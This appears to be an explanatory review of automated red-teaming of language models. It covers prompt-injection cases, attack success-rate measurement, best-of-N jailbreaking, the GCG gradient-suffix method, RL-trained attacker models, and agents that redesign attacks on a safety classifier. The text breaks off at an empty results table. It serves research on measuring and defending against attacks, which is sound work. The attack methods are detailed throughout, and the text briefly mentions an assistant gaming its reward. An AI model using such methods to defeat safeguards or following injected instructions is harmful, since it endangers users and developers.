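# Attacker language models trained by reinforcement learning, compared with token-gradient search and sampling as ways to find model failures

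## What does it mean to search for a model's failures, and where can the search take place?

A language model is a neural network that reads text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Developers train such models to refuse dangerous requests and to do what their users want, but the training leaves gaps. Red teaming is the practice of attacking a model to find those gaps. Some red teamers want examples, because a single prompt that defeats a safeguard proves that the safeguard can fail, and the developer can then train the model on that prompt. Others want a number that lets them compare the safety of two models or the strength of two attacks. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that published numbers often don't support such comparisons, mostly because researchers who appear to measure the same thing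 are measuring different things.

Two common kinds of failure are jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that a user, acting as the attacker, gives a model to make it produce what its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is text planted in material that a model reads, such as an email or a web page, that makes the model follow instructions from someone other than its user. The user is usually the victim of a prompt injection.

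OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a prompt injection against an agent that operates a web browser. An attacker emails the user instructions for the agent to write a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent opens the email while doing this task and sends the resignation instead. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, attributes the underlying weakness to the design of language models, which receive data and instructions through the same channel, so whoever controls the data can try to issue instructions.

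### Target, attacker and judge

Every red-teaming method has a target, an attacker and a judge. The target is the model under attack, sometimes together with its developer's filters and instructions. The attacker proposes inputs, and may be a person, an algorithm or another language model. The judge is the program, classifier or model that labels each of the target's replies as a failure or not. In the automated systems that Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) survey in *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, the attacker uses the judge's label on each attempt to alter the next one.

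*Red-Bandit* (2025), a paper on automated attackers, states the task in one line:

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \; r(\mathcal{T}(p))$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of possible prompts, $\mathcal{T}(p)$ is the target's reply to the prompt $p$, and $r$ is a score for how harmful the reply is. There are too many prompts to try them all. Llama 2, an open model that many attack papers use as a target, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about $10^{90}$ strings of twenty tokens. An attacker can test only a tiny fraction of them, limited by its query budget, which is the number of times it may run the target.

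Attacks differ by orders of magnitude in how many times they query the target model. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the best-known gradient attack, takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, which comes to 256,000 queries for one twenty-token suffix. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran PAIR, an attack in which a helper model keeps rewording the request, and allowed at most nine replies from the target per goal. They also point out that attacks using the same number of replies can need different amounts of computation, since gradient calculations, helper models and long replies all add to it.

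A judge stands in for a careful human decision about what counts as harm, and a simple judge can be very inaccurate. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight jailbreak methods on three open models and scored the results with different judges. One method translates a request into a language such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic and translates the reply back. Its success rate was 96.0% under a judge that only checks for refusal phrases, but 2.7% under a language model that scored how specific and convincing each reply was. The researchers read 50 of the replies from one target and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, so they contained neither a refusal nor any help.

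### One attempt and many

Attack success rate, the usual summary figure, has a misleading name. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that it measures the share of goals the attacker achieves, where a goal is one harmful request on a list, rather than the share of attacks that work. An attacker who tries fifty times on every goal can therefore report a high rate even if nearly all attempts fail.

Suppose an attacker has a list of 100 harmful requests and two target models. Target A complies with each request 1% of the time, while target B always complies with one particular request and never with the others. If the attacker tries each request once, the expected success rate is 1% against both. If the attacker tries each request 100 times and counts it as successful when any reply complies, the expected rate against target A rises to $1-(1-0.01)^{100}$, or about 63%, but the rate against target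 B stays at 1%. The success rate per attempt and the success rate within $k$ attempts therefore can't be calculated from each other alone.

Real models fall somewhere between A and B. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong injections succeeded against the Anthropic model in 4.7% of single attempts, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates would have been about 38% within ten and over 99% within a hundred. The lower rate at a hundred suggests that nearly every attempt failed for some goals, while others took only a few attempts. Later models have much lower rates, but these still rise several-fold with repeated attempts. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting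 Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen on a different benchmark, where the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0% within fifteen.

Comparisons of attack methods can mislead when one method gets more attempts than another. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published result in which Generation Exploitation, which samples many replies under varied settings, beat GCG by 89% to 31% on a version of Llama 2. Generation Exploitation was scored on the best of 392 replies to each request, and GCG on a single reply. If each reply has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time, so the two figures could not show which method was more effective.

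Some papers also use repetition to set a stricter standard of success. *The Great Pretender* (2026) scores each finished attack prompt with a repeated test that gets stricter as a parameter increases from 1 to 10. The success rate can fall sharply at higher values, because the stricter test removes prompts that had worked once by luck. A reader who sees "$k = 10$" beside a success rate needs to find out whether it means ten chances to succeed or a harder standard of success.

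### What the attacker can see, and three ways to use it

Nasr and colleagues, who broke twelve published defences with several kinds of attack, separate three levels of access to a target. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and can compute gradients, which measure how much and in which direction an output changes when an input or weight changes slightly. With access to output scores, the attacker can send any input and see the probabilities that the target assigns to possible next tokens, but not its internals. With text-only access, the attacker sees only the reply. The last two levels are both black-box access, but they differ greatly in practice. An attacker with scores can see that a change of wording has made compliance slightly more likely even though the reply is still a refusal, whereas an attacker with only text sees one refusal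 after another until something works.

These levels of access overlap. NIST notes that strings found by gradient methods on an open model sometimes work on closed ones, so attackers can use open weights to attack systems they can only query. Developers have the most access when they attack their own products. OpenAI, for example, shows its automated attacker the target's reasoning traces, which it hides from outside users.

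Sampling is the simplest method and needs only text. The attacker draws many attempts and keeps any that the judge counts as a failure. The attempts may be one request repeated, if the target's replies vary by chance, or many variations on it. In best-of-N sampling, the attacker makes N draws and succeeds if any of them works. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) stresses that this measure is meaningful only when the draws are different attempts. In pure sampling, no draw affects the next, but other black-box attacks use feedback. Nasr and colleagues, for instance, ran a genetic algorithm in which a language model suggests changes to the candidate prompts.

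Token-gradient search needs white-box access. The attacker picks a measurable sign of compliance, often the probability that the target begins its reply with a word like "Sure", and uses gradients through the target to choose which prompt tokens to replace. The resulting strings tend to look like gibberish, and Purpura and colleagues note that filters for improbable text commonly block them.

Reinforcement learning trains a second language model to write the attacks. This model produces candidate prompts, the target replies to them, and the judge's verdicts serve as rewards. A training algorithm adjusts the attacker's weights so that better-rewarded prompts become more likely. Recent work mostly uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each prompt against others drawn for the same goal. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) traces the approach to work by Perez and colleagues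 in 2022, which used a toxic-language classifier as the source of reward. Text-only access to the target is enough, since the gradients run only through the attacker. The method also suits targets that take actions as well as produce text. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning to attack its own browser agent partly because an attack's success depends on a long series of actions and is known only at the end.

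### Searching inputs and training weights

Sampling and token-gradient search are both forms of direct search, which changes the input without updating an attacker's weights. The result is a string that works on some goal, and the attacker usually has to start again for another goal unless the string happens to work there too. Reinforcement learning updates the weights of a model that writes inputs, and the trained model can write attacks for goals outside its training set. *PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on testing and hardening AI agents against prompt injection, describes the gain as amortisation, because training one attacker across many tasks spreads the exploration over all of them, while direct search starts exploring again for each task. The paper also reports that such attackers can produce thousands of working injections, enough to train a target to resist them.

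The weights being searched are always the attacker's. Someone who can alter the target's weights can simply train it to stop refusing. NIST lists this as a separate kind of attack, and it reveals little about how the unaltered model fails.

Token-gradient search and reinforcement learning both use gradients, but they take them from different models. Token-gradient search uses the target's gradient to help select better tokens. Reinforcement learning uses the attacker's gradient, whose direction depends on which of the attacker's own prompts earned reward. Even on a hard target, the probability of an opening "Sure" is never quite zero, so token-gradient search gets a usable signal from its first step, well before any reply complies. Training on pass-or-fail rewards gets no such signal until a prompt succeeds. *Climbing the Hill* (2026), which concerns attacks on frontier models with text-only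 access, calls this the cold-start problem. If every prompt in a group fails, every reward is zero, so the rewards don't distinguish between the prompts and the attacker does not improve.

The methods also overlap after training. A trained attacker can draw a hundred attempts per goal like any other sampler. While reasoning, OpenAI's attacker can also send a candidate injection to a simulator, get back the agent's simulated behavior, and revise the text several times before finalizing it. This is a search over inputs by a model trained with reinforcement learning. A fair count of its queries has to include both those used in training and those used on each attack.

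### Why the comparison matters beyond security

Developers also build AI systems by adjusting their weights to improve a score. NIST describes the pipeline behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. A network first learns to predict internet text, then to imitate ideal answers. Developers next fit a reward model to human comparisons between answers. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the network's weights so that the tokens it generates earn as much reward as possible. The reward model acts as a judge and, like the judge that checks for refusal phrases, only approximates what people want.

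Direct search on an imperfect score is known to find strange solutions. In image recognition, as Nasr and colleagues recall, simple gradient methods that need little compute alter pictures so that a classifier mislabels them, and do so more reliably than any human could. People disagree about whether training a model's weights also finds strange solutions. Some expect it to, because any score differs somewhere from the intention behind it, and a strong enough optimiser will exploit that difference whatever it is adjusting. Others reply that training is local, because it starts from a network trained on human text and can reward only outputs that the network already produces occasionally. A bizarre output that would score best may therefore never appear and be rewarded.

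The cold-start problem supports the second camp, since it shows that reinforcement learning can get stuck when better solutions exist but the attacker never samples them. The support is limited, because once training makes a rare success common, the attacker can then find similar attacks. OpenAI says that its attacker found strategies absent from both its human red-teaming campaign and outside reports, though it does not describe them as bizarre.

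The dispute is hard to settle for an ordinary assistant, because nobody has a list of the extreme solutions that training passed over. It is easier to settle for a trained attacker, because researchers can run direct search and reinforcement learning with the same target, judge, goals and query budget, and count what each one finds. In this comparison, an assistant that games its reward corresponds more closely to an attacker whose prompts satisfy the judge when the target has done nothing harmful. A weird prompt that does break the target is what the attacker is meant to find.

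## How many failures does sampling find without gradients or training?

Sampling finds a failure if it turns up often enough among the attacker's draws. Suppose each draw has the same chance $p$ of making the target fail, whatever happened on earlier draws. One draw misses with probability $1-p$ and $N$ draws all miss with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

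In the 2022 experiment by Perez and colleagues, an untrained attacker got offensive replies from DeepMind's Gopher model at a rate $p$ of 3.7%. At that rate, 80 draws give a 95% chance of at least one failure. If $p$ is 1 in 10,000, the same chance takes about 30,000 draws. For small $p$, it takes about $3/p$ draws, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A tester who sees no failure in 30,000 draws can therefore be 95% confident that $p$ is below about 1 in 10,000, but can't tell whether it is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a billion.

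The value of $p$ depends on the attacker as well as the target. If $q(x)$ is the probability that the attacker proposes the prompt $x$, and $s(x)$ is the probability that the target fails on it, then

$$p = \sum_x q(x)\,s(x)$$

The function $q$ is the attacker's proposal distribution. Drawing more samples leaves it unchanged.

### Why real curves rise more slowly

The formula holds for one goal, but $p$ differs between goals, as the Claude Opus 4.5 results suggested. *Depth, Not Breadth* applied random spelling changes to 100 harmful requests and sent each request 100 times to three small open models with no added defence. The average success rate per draw was 11.3% on Llama 3.1 8B, 17.4% on Qwen2.5 7B and 4.3% on Gemma 2 9B. If every request had its model's average rate, 100 draws would break over 98% of requests on each model. The measured figures were 89%, 92% and 62%. They are lower because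 easy requests raise the average, but repeated successes on the same request don't increase the number of requests broken.

As a rough rule, $N$ draws break most goals whose $p$ is well above $1/N$ and few whose $p$ is well below it. The curve of success against $N$ therefore shows how $p$ varies across the benchmark. The share of unbroken goals would shrink exponentially with $N$ if every goal had the same $p$, but it shrinks much more slowly when many goals have a low $p$.

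Variation in $p$ across requests can reverse a comparison between defences. On Gemma 2, a defence called SAGE, which has the target assess a request before answering it, stopped 99.8% of draws. A separate classifier that screens requests stopped 95.6%. If $p$ were the same for every request, a hundred draws would break about 18% of requests through SAGE and 99% through the classifier. In fact, they broke 12 of 100 requests through SAGE and 10 of 100 through the classifier. The classifier let through far more draws, but they were concentrated on a few requests.

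### Best-of-N Jailbreaking and its power law

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. For each request, a program scrambled letters, capitalised some at random and altered a few characters, keeping the text readable. It sent the result to the target model and repeated this with fresh changes until the target complied or the program had made 10,000 attempts. GPT-4o judged the replies, and the researchers read every reply it flagged. They counted a reply as a success if it gave relevant information, even if the information was incomplete.

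Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain words, and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with none. With up to 10,000 altered versions of each request, the rates rose to 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and reached 89% on GPT-4o. A hundred versions were enough to get compliance with 41% of requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and with 50% on GPT-4o at a cost of about $9.

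Most of the effect came from varying the prompt. Sending 500 altered versions of each request succeeded on 3.5 times as many requests as sending the unaltered request 500 times on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and on 22 times as many on GPT-4o. Setting the targets' temperature, which controls how random the replies are, to zero lowered the final success rate by between 0.7 percentage points (Claude 3 Opus) and 27.7 (Gemini 1.5 Pro).

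Sending a successful prompt again at the normal temperature, however, produced another harmful reply only 15% to 46% of the time, depending on the model. How hard it was to get a harmful reply depended more on the request than on its spelling. Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by the number of draws each one needed, and the rankings for most pairs of models correlated at 0.6 to 0.8.

The success rates followed a curve that the researchers fitted with a power law, where $a$ and $b$ are constants for each model:

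$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$$

If $b = 0.3$, each tenfold increase in $N$ halves the left-hand side, so an attack success rate (ASR) of 25% at 100 draws would become 50% at 1,000 and 71% at 10,000. Hughes and colleagues fitted the law to the first 1,000 draws and predicted the ASR at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points on text. The predictions were too low for models with a high final ASR.

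Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the curve isn't a true power law. Feng and colleagues had assumed that $p$ follows a Beta distribution across requests, which yields an exact power law for the share still unbroken. Biroli instead assumes that the logarithm of $p$ follows a bell curve, which implies fewer extremely hard requests. The exponent then grows slowly with $N$, so a power law fitted to small budgets should underestimate how many requests break at large ones. Hughes and colleagues found errors in this direction.

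Biroli fitted a five-parameter model to at most 100 variations per prompt and used it to predict results at 10,000. For Qwen2.5 7B, a typical request has a fitted $p \approx 1.2\%$ and takes about 240 draws for a 95% chance of success. A request two standard deviations harder has $p \approx 0.036\%$ and takes about 8,200. Others have reported that the power law gives way to faster, exponential growth at large numbers of draws. Biroli finds this consistent with the small size of the benchmarks, because once only the hardest request in a finite list is left, the curve follows that request's single value of $p$.

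The 2026 evidence is narrower than the 2024 evidence because it covers only open models. Biroli's targets have three to nine billion parameters, and most of the experiments add noise to the model's numerical representation of the prompt, which an outside attacker can't do. The largest model in *Depth, Not Breadth* has 70 billion parameters. Neither paper shows how quickly random spelling changes would succeed on a current frontier model.

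### Failures too rare to sample

Deployed models answer billions of queries a day, so a developer may care about a failure that happens once in a million queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from a few hundred or thousand test queries. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that sending it once produces the unwanted behaviour, instead of recording whether it fails. Even a query that has never produced the behaviour has a measurable probability, and the largest of these probabilities follow a pattern.

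The method converts each probability $p$ to a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that for the highest scores the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above $\psi$ falls along a straight line:

$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the one-in-$n$ query. Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has a 1 in $10^8$ chance of eliciting the behaviour, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a 1 in $10^4$ chance. The number of zeros has halved, and under the fitted line it halves again with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The most dangerous query in 10,000 would have a 1 in 100 chance, and the most dangerous in 100,000 would have a 1 in 10 chance.

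To check the forecasts, the researchers had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured how likely Anthropic models were to answer with a specific harmful sentence. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the prediction was within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of cases. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method that extends the tail with a straight line. Underestimates are the dangerous error because they give a developer false confidence.

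The forecasts can fail in several ways. The line is fitted to ten points, so a few unusual queries can shift it a lot, and a small test set may not reach the part of the tail where the trend is linear. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would require running them. Most importantly, the method assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. An attacker who adapts to the target changes that distribution, so the fitted line no longer applies.

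Forecasts can also help a red teamer decide how to spend a sampling budget. Jones and colleagues compared many queries written by Claude 3.5 Haiku with fewer written by the more expensive Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The forecast picked the better option in 63% of settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common winner. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

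In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested ways to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to appear in a typical sample. They used small transformers with one, two or four layers and asked how often random input would make a model output one chosen token. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, which lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, usually too few for plain sampling to produce the token even once.

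Importance sampling worked best. It draws inputs from an altered distribution in which failures are common, then corrects for the alteration. If the altered distribution makes an input 1,000 times more likely, a failure on that input counts as a thousandth of a failure. One version finds the inputs with a step borrowed from the attack algorithm GCG. The other approach, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and extrapolates from it to estimate the probability of the rare output. One variant splits each set of internal values into two parts, assumes the parts are independent, and combines every first part with every second part, turning $n$ samples into $n^2$ artificial ones. It did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling.

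Importance sampling still has to find inputs that make the model fail. Wu and Hilton illustrate this limit with a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function. No feasible search can find an input that gives one specified output, but the probability of that output can be estimated by treating the hash as random. Their experiments are also far from real attacks, since the inputs are independently drawn tokens and the behaviour is a single token.

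*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps, each conditional on the one before, and multiplies their probabilities. For example, nine steps with a one in ten chance each give a probability of one in a billion. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the risk of individual queries, then uses extreme value theory to forecast the highest risk among queries that nobody has sent yet.

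### Letting earlier results guide the next draw

Guided sampling uses the results of earlier attempts to change the proposal distribution during the attack. If $p_i$ is the chance of success on attempt $i$ given the failures before it, the chance of at least one success becomes

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)$$

Feedback helps if it raises the later $p_i$. The model proposing the attempts stays frozen, and only its prompt changes.

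Tree search is one way to find failures without gradients or training. A language model writes several rewordings of a request, a judge scores the target's replies, and the best-scoring rewordings become the starting points for the next round. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which Mehrotra and colleagues published in 2023, also discards rewordings that drift from the original request before sending them to the target.

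Nasr and colleagues tested prompt injection defences with an evolutionary search that has three parts. The controller stores past attempts and chooses which ones to build on. It sorts them into a grid by length and diversity and keeps only the best one in each cell, so that a strong long attack doesn't displace a strong short one. The mutator, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives a selection of past attempts with their scores and the target's responses, and writes eight new ones at a time. The scorer runs each new attempt on the target and records the result.

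The scorer was the hardest part to design. If it had reported only success or failure, the search would have had the same cold-start problem as reinforcement learning and amounted to random search. Nasr and colleagues therefore passed the target's full output to the mutator and had another language model rate each attempt from 1 to 10. The choice of evolutionary algorithm mattered much less, since a simpler version with a single pool did almost as well.

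Each attack had a budget of 800 queries, but most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200. Nasr and colleagues suspect that extra queries would help more in parallel than in longer sequences, and expect independent restarts to help because results varied a lot between runs. The best-of-N formula would then apply again, with each full search counted as one draw.

Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*, tested a method that falls between guided sampling and a trained attacker. They trained a small neural network to choose among five edits, such as shortening a prompt or combining two, while a frozen language model carried out the chosen edit. Adding five more edits made the attacks less successful within the same training budget. The researchers suggest that having more options made it harder to learn which edits to choose.

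### What sampling cannot reach

Sampling almost never finds a failure if the attacker almost never proposes the inputs that trigger it. *Depth, Not Breadth* describes an accidental example of the extreme case, where the attacker proposes only one input. One of its attacks used a fixed template and the target ran at temperature zero, so a hundred draws were effectively one attempt repeated. Raising the temperature fixed the problem, and the paper recommends counting the distinct replies in any best-of-N test.

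The same experiments show how much the choice of proposals can matter. Against SAGE, a hundred draws of random spelling changes broke 3% of requests on Llama 3.1 8B and none on Qwen2.5 7B or Gemma 2 9B. A hundred draws of a template that recasts the request as a code-completion task broke 67%, 22% and 15%, respectively. Under a stricter standard that required operationally useful detail in the reply, the template's rates fell to 24%, 8% and 1%. A larger budget might have found failures with spelling changes on Qwen and Gemma, but random misspelling cannot recast a request as a code-completion task.

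Using a language model to propose attacks widens the range of attacks tried, and feedback widens it further. In the search that Nasr and colleagues ran, the model proposed encodings such as Base64 without being told to. But its proposals are still the kinds of text that a language model tends to write. If the model gives each token in a particular string of twenty unrelated tokens a one in a thousand chance, it would produce that string about once in $10^{60}$ draws. Many different strings might break the target, which improves the odds, but sampling gives no information about where they are.

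Whether these unreachable failures matter depends on the purpose of the search. Jones and colleagues point out that optimisation can find failures too rare ever to occur in use, and can also miss common ones if it searches the wrong kind of input. A failure that realistic sampling never finds may not matter to a developer worried about ordinary users, but an attacker with gradients can search for the string that triggers it.

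## How does token-gradient search work, and how strong is it now?

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced GCG, the standard algorithm for finding such strings, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG leaves the user's harmful request unchanged and adds a suffix of filler, such as a row of exclamation marks. It then replaces the suffix's tokens one at a time.

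### A number to minimise

As their sign of compliance, Zou and colleagues use the probability that the target opens its reply with a target string, a sentence that starts with "Sure, here is" and restates the request. If $x$ is the whole prompt, including the suffix, and $t_1, \dots, t_H$ are the tokens of the target string, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

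Suppose the string has ten tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.5 given the tokens before it, the loss is 6.9 and about one reply in a thousand begins with the string. If each has a probability of 0.99, the loss is 0.1 and about 90% of replies begin with it.

Zou and colleagues chose this string because they found that a model that begins by affirmatively restating the request tends to go on to answer it. Targeting a complete harmful answer would tie the search to one wording when many would do, and the suffix would work for only one request. Targeting only the word "Sure" would be too loose, because a suffix that tells the model to forget the request and tell a joke also makes "Sure" more likely.

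### One step of the search

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a twenty-token suffix has 640,000 possible single-token replacements. Testing them all on the target model at every step would take too long, so GCG uses a gradient to estimate all their effects at once.

One can write each token as a one-hot vector, a list with an entry for every token in the vocabulary, where the current token's entry is 1 and all the others are 0. The model multiplies this vector by a table of numbers before doing anything else, so the loss has a derivative with respect to every entry, including the zeros. Let $g_{i,v}$ be the derivative for token $v$ at position $i$. Replacing token $a$ with token $b$ changes $a$'s entry from 1 to 0 and $b$'s entry from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the loss is

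$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx g_{i,b} - g_{i,a}$$

The term $g_{i,a}$ is the same for every replacement at that position, so the tokens with the most negative derivatives are the most promising. GCG shortlists the top 256 at each position, which gives 5,120 candidate replacements across the suffix.

These estimates are rough because a derivative describes the effect of a tiny change, while replacing a token is a discrete jump. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to make the shortlist. It picks 512 of the shortlisted replacements at random, makes each one in a separate copy of the prompt, and runs the target on every copy to measure its true loss. The copy with the lowest loss becomes the prompt for the next step, even if its loss is higher than the current prompt's.

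An earlier algorithm, AutoPrompt, is almost identical to GCG, but it chooses one position at each step and tries replacements only there. Zou and colleagues gave both algorithms the same number of evaluations to search for prompts that would make a model output an exact harmful sentence. GCG succeeded for 88% of sentences on Vicuna 7B, an open chat model, and 57% on Llama 2 7B Chat, while AutoPrompt succeeded for 25% and 3%, respectively. GBDA and PEZ, which search over continuous approximations of tokens and convert the result to real tokens, did not succeed for any sentence.

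### What a suffix costs

A standard GCG run makes 500 gradient calculations and 256,000 evaluations of the target. Each evaluation takes less computation than a query in best-of-N sampling, because GCG only computes the probability of a fixed opening instead of generating a reply. Computation grows roughly with the number of tokens processed, so with a forty-token prompt, a twenty-token opening and a 512-token reply, 256,000 evaluations take about as much computation as 28,000 complete replies.

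Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found in *HarmBench* that GCG took 20 minutes to produce one prompt against a seven-billion-parameter model on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that speed, producing one prompt for each of the benchmark's 400 text-only requests would take about five and a half days on a single processor.

An attacker can use less computation per request by searching for one suffix that works on many requests. GCG adds up the gradients and losses across the requests. It starts with one request and adds another whenever the current suffix works on all those included so far, which Zou and colleagues found better than starting with all of them. On Llama 2 7B Chat, a suffix from a search over 25 requests worked on 84% of 100 new requests, while separate searches for individual requests succeeded only 56% of the time. This suggests that many of the separate searches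 failed even though a working suffix existed.

### Suffixes on models the attacker cannot see inside

GCG can also sum the loss over several models, in the hope that the suffix will work on a model whose weights the attacker doesn't have. Zou and colleagues ran the search on two families of open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and tested the suffixes on commercial models with 388 harmful requests. They counted an attack as successful if any of three suffixes, or a fourth made by joining them, worked. The success rate was 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 66.0% on Google's PaLM 2, 47.9% on Claude 1, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. Because PaLM 2's replies varied, a prompt succeeded on that model if any of eight replies complied.

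The researchers suggest that the suffixes worked well on the GPT models because Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's outputs. They also found that longer searches could hurt transfer. In the first half of a 500-step run, success on models outside the search rose as the loss fell, but in the second half the loss levelled off and success on those models began to drop, probably because the suffix was fitting quirks of the models in the search. All of these commercial models date from 2023, and current ones may respond very differently.

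### A low loss is not a harmful reply

The loss measures how likely the target is to begin with an affirmative opening, not how harmful its reply is. A search can reach a low loss with a suffix that makes the target begin with "Sure, here is" and then give a useless answer, and it can pass over a suffix that makes the target comply fully without those words. Some later variants instead optimize a judge's score of the target's generated replies, an objective borrowed from reinforcement learning.

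Early GCG experiments also relied on judges that only check for refusal phrases. The list of phrases in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) includes "illegal" and "OpenAI", so a complete harmful answer that mentioned either would count as a failed attack. Mazeika and colleagues found that, with such judges, changing the number of tokens the target generates could change a method's success rate by up to 30%. Earlier papers had not used a standard number.

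### HarmBench's comparison in 2024

Mazeika and colleagues built HarmBench because papers on automated attacks had used at least nine different evaluation set-ups, which made their results almost impossible to compare. They ran 18 attack methods on 33 models, gave every target 512 tokens for its reply, and judged most replies with a version of Llama 2 13B they trained for the purpose. This judge agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time.

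GCG was the most effective attack on the more robust models, but it still failed on most requests, succeeding on 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for the 13B version. The 7B figure is well below the 56% that Zou and colleagues reported for separate searches on the same model, but the requests and judges were different. Every attack had a low success rate on at least one model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. Larger models within a family were no harder to break than smaller ones.

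Two decisions made the comparison between GCG and other attacks less favourable to the other attacks. Mazeika and colleagues saved money by using the open model Mixtral 8x7B in place of the closed models that some methods normally use to write or score attacks, which they acknowledge could weaken those attacks. They also left out the reinforcement learning attack of Perez and colleagues because training a separate attacker for each harmful request cost too much, so the comparison can't show whether GCG was stronger than a trained attacker.

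HarmBench also used GCG to harden a model. The method kept a pool of 180 attack prompts, updated a few at a time with five GCG steps, and trained the model to refuse them. Training took 16 hours on eight A100s, after which GCG succeeded on only 5.9% of requests. Robustness improved less against PAIR and TAP, which use a language model to write readable prompts. GCG could no longer reach a low loss on the hardened model, but a better optimiser might have.

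### Still unreliable in 2025

Nasr and colleagues judged gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable" because the number of possible prompts is enormous and a small change in wording can change a model's behaviour greatly and unpredictably. They generally recommended methods that work directly on text. They also described existing automated attacks as slow, expensive and dependent on extensive tuning, and noted that expert humans routinely beat them. Gradient attacks can still work well on particular targets. The researchers' own gradient attack had a 96% success rate against RPO, a defence that adds an optimised protective prompt, compared with 98% for their reinforcement learning attack.

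### Coding agents redesign the optimiser

In *Claudini* (2026), coding agents took over the tuning and redesign of these algorithms. The main agent was Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's Claude Code. It received 33 published attack algorithms, their results, and a script that scored any new algorithm under a fixed compute budget. The agent studied the results, wrote a new algorithm, tested it and used the outcome to plan the next one. It repeated this loop a hundred times or more with little human help. The agent wrote the programs that searched for attack strings, not the strings themselves.

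The researchers measured the budget in floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, so that no algorithm could do better just by using more computation. One common budget was $10^{17}$ operations per string. By the paper's formula, the 256,000 evaluations in a standard GCG run take about $9 \times 10^{16}$ operations for a seven-billion-parameter model and 25 tokens of text, so this budget allows roughly one run.

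In one experiment, the agent attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe under a given policy. The attack adds thirty tokens to a harmful message to make the model skip its reasoning and label the message safe. The agent developed its algorithms on a single request with a small compute budget. The researchers then tested them on 40 other requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, with 300 times the compute. The best published algorithm, an improved version of GCG called I-GCG, succeeded on 47.5% of these requests, while the best algorithms from two agent runs succeeded on 75% and 80%. Success means that the filter labeled the message safe. The experiment did not check whether a model behind the filter would answer it.

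The stronger algorithm still uses GCG's gradient shortlist but can combine up to seven of the best replacements in one step. After the first 10% of the budget, it also regularly changes a few tokens of its best suffix at random and resumes the search from there. This helps when no single replacement would improve the suffix.

The other main experiment used a task with no harmful content. The agent had to design an algorithm for finding 15 input tokens that make a model output 10 randomly chosen tokens. Random tokens carry no meaning for an algorithm to exploit, so the task mostly tests the optimiser. For comparison, the researchers automatically tuned 25 of the published algorithms, with 100 trials each. The table gives the average loss on random sequences held back from the agent, where lower is better. The agent never worked with Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3 8B.

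| Algorithm | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
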